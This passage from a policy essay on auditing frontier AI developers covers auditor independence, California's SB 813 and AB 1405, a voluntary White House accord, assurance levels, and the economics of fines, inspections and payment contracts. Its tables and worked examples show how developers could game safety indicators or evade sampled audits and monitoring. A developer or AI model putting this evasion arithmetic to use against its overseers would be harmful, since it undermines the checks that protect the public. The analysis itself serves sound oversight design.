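A central pool would remove the auditor's financial reason to please a developer, but AI evaluators would still need the developer's permission to see its next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that because taking part is voluntary, evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories. Evaluators can feel this pressure even if they take no money from the developer, so they would need a legal right of access as well as a pool.

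Evaluators also rely on what a developer's staff will tell them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. Whichever account is right, employees who fear dismissal will be less frank when auditors interview them.

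The pool would not have to be large. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the most thorough audits would cost several million dollars a year for each company. At $5 million each, auditing ten developers would cost $50 million a year, which an industry levy could easily raise. They list other possible payers, including insurers, who have a financial interest in an accurate account of the risk. But an insurer's interest stops at its policy limit, so it would pay auditors to look for the losses it covers, which would not include the worst catastrophes. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform.

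### From a legal defence to a piece of evidence

California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI, and the value of a certificate under its SB 813 changed considerably during drafting. In the 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify developers. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the developer had caused the harm through intentional misconduct. This protection would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

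The governor signed a much weaker version of the bill on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm writing on Mondaq calls the exact meaning unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. A judge could presumably ask how thorough the audit was, a question that a developer with a complete defence could have avoided. Unlike Illinois's SB 315, the law does not require anyone to have an audit.

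The state will designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations. It must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and reach their conclusions free of the developer's control. A developer may pay them at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

This rule prevents an open bribe but still leaves an auditor with a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor hopes for five more years of work from a client at $1 million a year, and a harsh report would cut the chance of getting it from 80 to 30 percent. The harsh report would cost the auditor an average of $2.5 million in future fees, even though this year's fee stays the same. Gujarat's lottery removed this incentive because a plant could not choose which auditor came back.

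A second law, AB 1405, requires anyone offering to audit AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state first, starting in 2029. According to Mondaq, auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company being audited in the previous 12 months. They must also keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years. The law doesn't seem to require routine rechecks, but these records would make them possible.

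Nine days after signing both laws, the governor ordered officials to move faster. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and complete key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027 (Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026)). He also asked for advice by 16 November 2026 on whether to place verifiers inside frontier laboratories and require companies to have their safety filings checked.

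### The software industry's objections

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 in a letter two weeks before the governor signed it. BSA (2026) argued that California was creating a class of official auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should examine. It also argued that the state might favour some audit methods too early, since they are still developing. BSA complained that the bill did not require auditors to have a minimum level of experience, hold a recognised accreditation or have their methods validated.

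The complaint about qualifications is the stronger of the two. State approval can make a weak auditor look credible to a court or a customer, and the law leaves officials to write most of the criteria. But the two complaints are hard to satisfy together. If the state demands validated methods, it has to decide which methods are valid, and BSA thinks it is too soon for that. BSA would rather the state rely on international standards and accreditation, which could settle some of these questions without a California rule. However, the standards would take time to agree on, and frontier models change every few months.

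BSA's other main objection is that companies will feel forced to buy voluntary audits to protect themselves in court. It wanted a provision that the absence of an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. The prediction is plausible, and many supporters of the law would welcome the result. A better reason for concern is that a company buying an audit to show to a judge has little incentive to pay an auditor to search hard for faults.

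BSA instead supports requiring companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of high-risk systems. Companies would produce these governance indicators themselves, so somebody would still have to check them.

### Licensed auditors and a federal deadline

On 18 November, the governor's experts recommended that California license verification organisations and revoke the licences of any that lack independence or expertise. The federal FRONTIER Act would give that power to an official in Washington. The experts also suggested that the state consider choosing the auditor for each evaluation itself, CalMatters reports. Under their proposals, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. The legislature would have to pass new laws to do this.

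Having the state assign auditors would address both the $2.5 million incentive and the fear of losing access, provided that developers had to admit whoever the state sent. The experts' funding proposal would do less. It would add a surcharge to the fees that developers pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a public computing service. Unlike under Gujarat's pool, developers would still pay their auditors, and each audit would be slightly more expensive.

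The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary White House accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. Under the accord, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess each company's safety controls and report to an independent committee of the company's board (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). There is no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*).

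On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which quotes the statement, adds that each company will aim to have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. California does not have to publish its criteria for verification organisations until four months after the hiring deadline, so the companies will be choosing auditors before even the most active state has said what makes one competent or independent.

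| | Gujarat trial | California's 2026 laws | November proposals | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Lottery | Developer | Possibly the state | Developer |
| Who pays | Central pool | Developer, at market rates | Developer, with a surcharge | Developer |
| Who oversees the auditor | Experts who repeat 20% of visits | State, which can withdraw its recognition | State, which can revoke a licence | Committee of the developer's board |

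### What an auditor can conclude

An independent auditor can still vouch only for what it has seen. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At higher levels, the auditor sees more of the company and relies less on the company's unverified claims.

| Level | What the auditor sees | Example of what it could conclude | What it could still miss |
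|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, typically a few weeks | Several versions of the model through an interface, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Anything the company hides, and abilities that take skill to draw out |
| AAL-2, several months | Samples of training and test records, safety documents, past incidents, and staff in several departments | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
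| AAL-3, several years | All models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Elaborate deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, continuous | The above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

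Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if significant investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits, but they are candid about what audits at each level would miss.

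The difference between the first two levels matters most for a licence or payment today. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it, so the audit does little to protect against a developer that games its indicators. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one on sale. That would catch a company that published only its best results, or that submitted a special version as Meta did to Chatbot Arena. The auditor also reads records of decisions and interviews the people who made them, which would show whether staff follow the written safety plan.

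An AAL-2 auditor works from samples. Suppose a developer made 200 safety decisions in a year and broke its own rules in four of them. An auditor who examines 20 at random has a 35 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If the developer chooses the 20, the chance may be zero. So who picks the sample can matter as much as how many documents the auditor reads.

More access helps only if the auditor has enough people to use it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access as employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents (Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Krell's employer sells security services, but the objection is reasonable. If the share of violations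 is the same, an auditor who reads 20 decisions has about the same chance of finding a violation among 2,000 as among 200, but would know far less about any particular model.

Who pays for an audit also limits the level it can reach. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for an AAL-3 audit. SB 813 lets the developer pay, so an audit funded that way could not reach the top two levels, however much the auditor saw.

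### When gaming still pays

A 35 percent chance of discovery may or may not deter a developer, depending on what it could gain by cheating and what it would lose if someone caught it. If gaming an indicator is worth G, the chance of detection is q and the penalty is F, a developer that cares only about money will be deterred when:

q × F ≥ G, or F ≥ G/q

Suppose gaming a test lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra €100 million, and the chance of detection is 10 percent. The fine would have to reach €1 billion to offset that gain on average. The EU's AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined at most €600 million. Its expected fine would be €60 million, so gaming the test would leave it €40 million better off on average.

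| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter a €100 million gain | Share of a €20 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €2 billion | 10% |
| 10% | €1 billion | 5% |
| 17% | €600 million | 3% |
| 35% | €286 million | 1.4% |
| 50% | €200 million | 1% |

American fines are far smaller. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. At a 10 percent chance of detection, that would deter only violations that gain the developer less than $100,000. A developer could face several such fines at once, but it would take 1,000 maximum fines to reach $1 billion.

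In the formula, q has to be the chance that the developer ends up paying, which can be much lower than the chance that an auditor notices something. In a second part of their trial, Duflo and colleagues doubled government inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations and threatened more of them with closure. In the preliminary results, however, pollution did not fall significantly, and the researchers suggest this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a real sanction. If auditors uncovered 40 percent of gaming by AI developers but regulators fined only a quarter of the companies caught, q would be 10 percent.

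A regulator that can suspend a model has a stronger threat than a fine. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion would miss about €1.2 billion of sales if its whole business were suspended for three weeks. It would lose less than that in profit, and some customers would buy later instead, but an executive might still fear the suspension more than a €600 million fine.

Very large fines can be costly for honest developers when the evidence is uncertain, as evidence about test scores often is. If regulators wrongly found 1 percent of honest developers guilty of gaming, a €1 billion fine would cost each honest developer an average of €10 million. Better audits would reduce this cost. If they raised the chance of detection from 10 to 20 percent, the necessary fine would halve to €500 million, which is within the European cap. Several million euros a year for a thorough audit would be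 a small expense for a developer of that size, provided that somebody else chose the auditor.

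## How much weight indicators should carry in a payment or licence

An auditor can tell whether an indicator is accurate today, but a payer still has to decide how much money or permission should depend on it. The more that depends on it, the more developers gain by gaming it. The linear reward model left this out because its indicator was assumed to respond to effort in the same way at every rate of pay.

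Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, let the indicator get worse as its weight rises. In their model, everyone has a true quality and a separate ability to game:

score = quality + m × β × gaming ability

Here β is the weight the payer gives the score, and m measures how easy the score is to manipulate. The payer wants each reward to match true quality as closely as possible.

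Suppose a government wants to pay developers according to how careful they are, but can see only an audit score. Before any money depends on the score, it measures care exactly, so the government gives it full weight. Developers then start gaming the score, some much more skilfully than others, and the government cuts the weight. It might keep adjusting until it reaches 0.7, the weight that best fits the data developers produce under that same weight. Frankel and Kartik prove that the weight should be lower than this, perhaps 0.6. The table applies their formulas to a case where developers' ability to game the score is unrelated to how careful they are. Ignoring the score would give an error of 100 percent.

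| Weight on the score, β | Weight the resulting data would justify | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 27% |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 87% |

Most of the benefit comes from moving away from full weight, and the last reduction, from 0.7 to 0.6, adds little. That reduction is also the hardest to maintain, because at 0.6 the score will appear from the data to deserve more weight. Officials will then want to raise the weight, and developers who expect this will start gaming the score in advance. The government therefore has to fix the weight in a contract or statute.

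The argument depends on some developers being better than others at gaming the indicators. If they all inflated their scores by the same amount, the government could subtract that amount. The assumption is reasonable for AI, because large companies with experienced compliance departments probably have an advantage over small ones.

### Practices, results or both

A payer can also divide its money between several measures. Economists who study farm payments have worked out when this helps.

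*Should We Pay for Ecosystem Service Outputs, Inputs or Both?* (White and Hanley, 2016) models a government that pays farmers to protect native vegetation. Each farmer contributes land, which the government can monitor at low cost, and effort, which it may not be able to observe. Land and effort determine the environmental result, with no random variation. Farmers differ in how much income they lose by setting land aside, and each farmer's loss is known only to that farmer.

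If the government knows every farmer's costs, paying for inputs (land and effort) works as well as paying for outputs. If it does not know them, a low-cost farmer can pretend to have high costs and collect the difference. Paying for inputs is then at least as good as paying for outputs, because the government can deter this by requiring less land and relatively more effort in the high-cost contract.

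A mixed contract is useful when the government cannot see effort, because it specifies both the land and the result. Only one level of effort will produce that result on that land, so the farmer has to supply it. White and Hanley recommend contracting on such "costly-to-fake" variables. In their simulation of bush conservation in Western Australia, the mixed contract and the input contract both scored 13,556 on their measure of social welfare, and the output contract scored 13,553, so the choice between inputs and outputs hardly mattered. A contract that relied on inspecting effort and fining farmers for any shortfall scored 13,233, about 2 percent lower.

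The computing power an AI developer gives its safety team is like the land, and how hard the team looks for dangers is like the effort. The result can't be observed, because nobody can measure averted harm. A payer could use a substitute that is hard to fake, such as the number of deliberately planted faults the team finds in a model. That would show whether the team was looking, but a team that finds planted faults may still miss unfamiliar ones.

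Luck matters in the model of Derissen and Quaas (2013), in *Combining performance-based and action-based payments to provide environmental goods under uncertainty*. Their government can see what the farmer does, but the farmer knows better how much it will achieve. The farmer is also risk-averse, which means accepting a lower average income in return for a more certain one. The payment has three parts:

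payment = b + a × action + p × result

The base payment b persuades the farmer to take part, and can be negative, like an entry fee. Derissen (2014), in *Managing ecological-economic systems under uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis that includes the paper, gives the best rates for a government that does not mind risk:

p = V/(V + K) and a = r × (1 − p)

Here r is the average result of one unit of action, and V is the variance in that result from farm to farm, which measures how much the government doesn't know. K is the product of the farmer's cost parameter, the farmer's risk aversion and the variance due to luck. One unit of result is worth 1.

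If r is 2, V is 1 and K is 3, the government should pay 0.25 for each unit of result and 1.5 for each unit of action. An average farmer then expects 1.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 2 for each unit of action, which is what that unit is worth. The total remains 2 for any values of V and K, so they change only how the government divides the reward between actions and results.

| Situation | What to pay for |
|---|---|
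| The payer can see all the practices but does not know what they cost | Practices |
| The payer cannot see an important practice but can measure the result | Visible practices and the result |
| The developer knows better which practices work, and luck plays no part | Results |
| The payer knows which practices work, and results depend partly on luck | Practices |
| The developer knows better, and results depend partly on luck | Both |

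The first two rows come from White and Hanley and the others from Derissen and Quaas. Frontier AI fits the last row best, since developers know far more than governments about what works, and a careless developer can avoid accidents for years by luck. But both models require a measurable result. Someone paying an AI developer would have to use test scores or incident records instead, so the formulas cannot supply a percentage for an AI contract.

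Derissen also finds that a risk-averse government should pay less for results. Paying for results leads farmers whose actions achieve a lot to do much more and other farmers to do much less, which widens the range of outcomes. A government that fears a catastrophe more than it values a good average is risk-averse in this way. As an illustration, the thesis estimates that combined payments to protect a rare butterfly in Germany could be worth several thousand euros per hectare more than a single type of payment. However, the estimate treats all the farmers as one and uses no data on how much luck affects the butterflies.

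Mixed payments may also attract more participants. In a survey experiment by the OECD, farmers in Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden wanted an average of €182 per hectare to adopt two practices. They wanted €147 if 10 percent of the payment also depended on results, €179 if 90 percent did, and €246 if all of it did. These figures need caution because farmers oddly asked for less when part of the payment depended on results, but the jump from €179 to €246 suggests that they value even a small guaranteed payment. In the OECD's simulations of nitrogen runoff, by contrast, purely result-based payments gave the best value and mixed payments came second. The OECD therefore prefers mixed payments largely because they could get enough farmers to join.

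### Pass marks and sliding scales

How a reward rises with the score matters as much as its size. Suppose a licence is worth $1 billion to a developer, and random errors typically move its test score by 5 points. One more point of real quality is worth $1 billion times the increase in the developer's chance of passing. The table compares this with a payment that rises evenly from nothing at a score of zero to $1 billion at 100.

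| Distance from the pass mark, above or below | Value of one more point, pass-fail licence | Value of one more point, graduated payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | $80 million | $10 million |
| 5 points | $48 million | $10 million |
| 10 points | $11 million | $10 million |
| 15 points | $0.9 million | $10 million |
| 20 points | $0.03 million | $10 million |

The licence concentrates the reward around the pass mark, so a developer 20 points below it gains almost nothing from a small honest improvement. But cheating that added 25 points would be worth about $840 million to that developer under the licence, compared with $250 million under the graduated payment.

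Pass-fail schemes also depend on the payer setting the pass mark correctly. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued in 1987 that a contract with only two levels of pay can work almost perfectly if the employer knows the worker's preferences and technology precisely, but that small mistakes can make it work badly (recalled in Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018, *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*).

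A graduated payment has a drawback too, since it rewards developers that improve but remain too dangerous to operate. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the government will want to prohibit its release, not pay its developer half the maximum. But a licence can also have several levels. A low score might permit only internal use, a higher score release to vetted customers, and the highest score public release. With five levels, each worth $200 million and 20 points apart, one more point would be worth between about $4 million and $16 million over most of the scale. The regulator would have to enforce five boundaries instead of one.

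### Six ways to make gaming harder

**Minimum scores.** A payer that adds indicators together lets a developer offset a bad score with a good one, as Transocean's bonus scheme did. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes scoring each use of an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A regulator would approve the use only if every score reached a minimum. Higher scores for risk and third-party effects would have to mean less harm, because the formula as written favours systems that do more harm. Nobody has tested the proposal. Its main drawback is that it would refuse some safe systems. If each of five independent tests wrongly fails 5 percent of safe systems, 23 percent will fail at least one.

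A bonus for doing well on two tasks together is a gentler alternative. MacDonald and Marx, cited by Ederer and colleagues, found that the best contract relies more on such bonuses when the employer has more need for both tasks.

**Undisclosed or rotating measures.** American law schools have cut full-time places to raise their students' median test scores, which counted towards a ranking with a public formula. To discourage such gaming, a payer can keep the weights secret or choose them by lot. Suppose a $10 million bonus will depend on either cybersecurity or biological safety, and a coin toss after the work is finished decides which. A risk-averse developer will divide its effort evenly, because that earns $5 million for certain, while working on only one earns either $10 million or nothing.

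In the model by Ederer and colleagues, keeping the agent uncertain about which measures will count works better than a published formula when the agent is risk-averse, only the agent knows which task it finds slightly easier, and measurement is accurate. It works worse when the agent barely minds risk, because the uncertainty no longer leads it to balance its effort across tasks. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars would barely notice a gamble over $10 million. It would care about a gamble over its licence, but a regulator would find it hard to justify closing a company at random. A reasonable compromise is to publish every measure that might count and choose among them by lot, as examiners publish a syllabus but not the questions.

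**Random deep inspection** can deter more gaming than a shallow audit of every developer for the same money. Suppose a payer has $10 million to check ten developers. It could give each a $1 million audit that catches 10 percent of gaming, or choose two at random for $5 million audits that catch 80 percent. Under the second plan, a developer that games has a 16 percent chance of being caught, compared with 10 percent under the first. The expected penalty must still exceed what the developer saves by gaming, which is the rule the earlier fine calculation used. In White and Hanley's simulation, an extra unit of effort cost a low-cost farmer about $154 and the fine for omitting it was $500, so the government had to inspect 31 percent of the time. Under random deep inspection, eight of the ten developers receive no inspection that year, which may be acceptable for a payment but not for a licence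 to release a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

**Delayed payment.** A payer learns more about a developer's work by waiting, because near misses and hidden faults come to light. In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) weigh this benefit against the agent's impatience. In their 2019 discussion paper, the best contract for an agent who does not mind risk has at most two payment dates. The earlier payment makes the job worth taking, and the later one rewards good work using what the payer has learned since. Waiting is expensive, though, because a developer that expects a 10 percent annual return would value $30 million in five years at only $18.6 million today.

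A payer could instead pay at once and demand the money back if something goes wrong. The developer could then use the money immediately, but the payer would have to recover it from a company that may contest the claim or have gone bankrupt. Hoffmann and colleagues rule out negative payments in their model, so the payer can withhold pay but cannot take it back. Holding the money in an independent account is a safer way to cover serious failures.

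**Expiry dates.** Saparning's certificates would expire, and a regulator could revoke them earlier after a serious incident. Expiry stops a developer from relying on a test that its newer models might fail, but it means repeating the test. Short contracts also discourage investments that take years to pay off. White and Hanley suggest a first contract of about three years, during which the government learns about the farmer, followed by one of more than ten years. Farmers will hide their true costs if they expect the government to use that information to demand more, so the government has to promise that new terms will leave nobody worse off. In White and Hanley's simulation, renegotiating on this basis raised welfare by only 0.03 percent, so the gain is a weak reason to choose two stages.

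Three years could cover several generations of AI models, so an AI contract could run for years, but each test result would expire when the developer released a substantially different model.

### A $100 million contract

In a hypothetical contract, a government offers a developer $100 million for safety work. It pays $40 million for documented actions and $30 million after an inspection. It holds the remaining $30 million for five years and pays it if no serious fault comes to light.

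Honest work costs the developer $60 million. A developer that does it always passes the inspection but loses the held sum 5 percent of the time through bad luck. Its average profit, in millions of dollars, is 40 + 30 + 0.95 × 30 − 60 = 38.5.

The developer could instead spend $20 million to produce the documents without doing most of the work. It would then fail the inspection half the time and lose the held sum 30 percent of the time. Its average profit would be 40 + 0.5 × 30 + 0.7 × 30 − 20 = $56 million, which is $17.5 million more than it would make by doing the work.

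Now suppose that failing the inspection also forfeits the first $40 million. Gaming then earns 0.5 × 70 + 0.7 × 30 − 20 = 36, slightly less than honest work. The government has made more of the money depend on the inspection without raising the total payment or improving the inspection. The table adds a stricter version, in which a developer that fails the inspection also loses the held sum, and shows what happens if inspectors catch only 40 percent of gaming. The table assumes that the inspection and the later loss are independent.

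| Rule after a failed inspection | Honest work | Gaming, 50% caught | Gaming, 40% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose $30 million | $38.5 million | $56 million | $59 million |
| Lose $70 million | $38.5 million | $36 million | $43 million |
| Lose all $100 million | $38.5 million | $25.5 million | $34.6 million |

If a developer stands to lose $70 million, the government has to catch at least 46 percent of gaming to make honesty more profitable. If the developer stands to lose everything, 36 percent is enough. Only the last row depends on the independence assumption. If the developers that failed the inspection were the same ones that would have lost the held sum anyway, forfeiting it would add less to the penalty.

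The example also yields a general rule for how much weight an indicator should carry. Let w be the money that depends on an indicator, h the chance that an honest developer earns it, and g the chance that a gaming developer does. Honesty pays better when:

total of w × (h − g), over all the indicators > extra cost of honest work

In the original contract, the inspection adds $15 million (30 × 0.5) to the incentive for honest work, and the held sum adds $7.5 million (30 × 0.25). The total of $22.5 million is less than the $40 million extra cost of honest work. The $40 million paid for documents adds nothing to the incentive, because both kinds of developer always earn it, though documents can still justify a payment that helps a developer cover its costs. If the government kept the $30 million held sum and required no forfeiture, it would have to put at least $65 million on the inspection,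 leaving at most $5 million for documents.

If $70 million depends on the inspection, honest work is only $2.5 million more profitable than gaming, and small changes can reverse that. If inspectors wrongly failed 5 percent of honest developers, the average profit from honest work would fall to $35 million, below the $36 million from gaming. Delay can also reverse it. If the developer discounts the held sum at 10 percent a year, honest work is worth $27.7 million and gaming $28.0 million. The government could avoid this by paying interest on the held sum, or by making the rest of the contract depend on the inspection too.

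The example assumes that the developer is either wholly honest or wholly dishonest, cares only about average profit, and gains nothing from gaming beyond the money it saves. In practice, gaming might also let it release a model earlier. An earlier release was worth €100 million in the fine calculation above, which would outweigh every difference in the table except a much larger penalty.

Most importantly, the example leaves out a catastrophe that ends the contract. If gaming raised the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected harm would rise by $1 billion, ten times the value of the whole contract. The government could withhold at most $100 million, and the disaster might happen after it had paid the last instalment. A developer that expected a disaster to destroy its business would already have a much stronger reason to take care than the $30 million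 held back, and a developer that dismissed the danger would expect to collect that money anyway.
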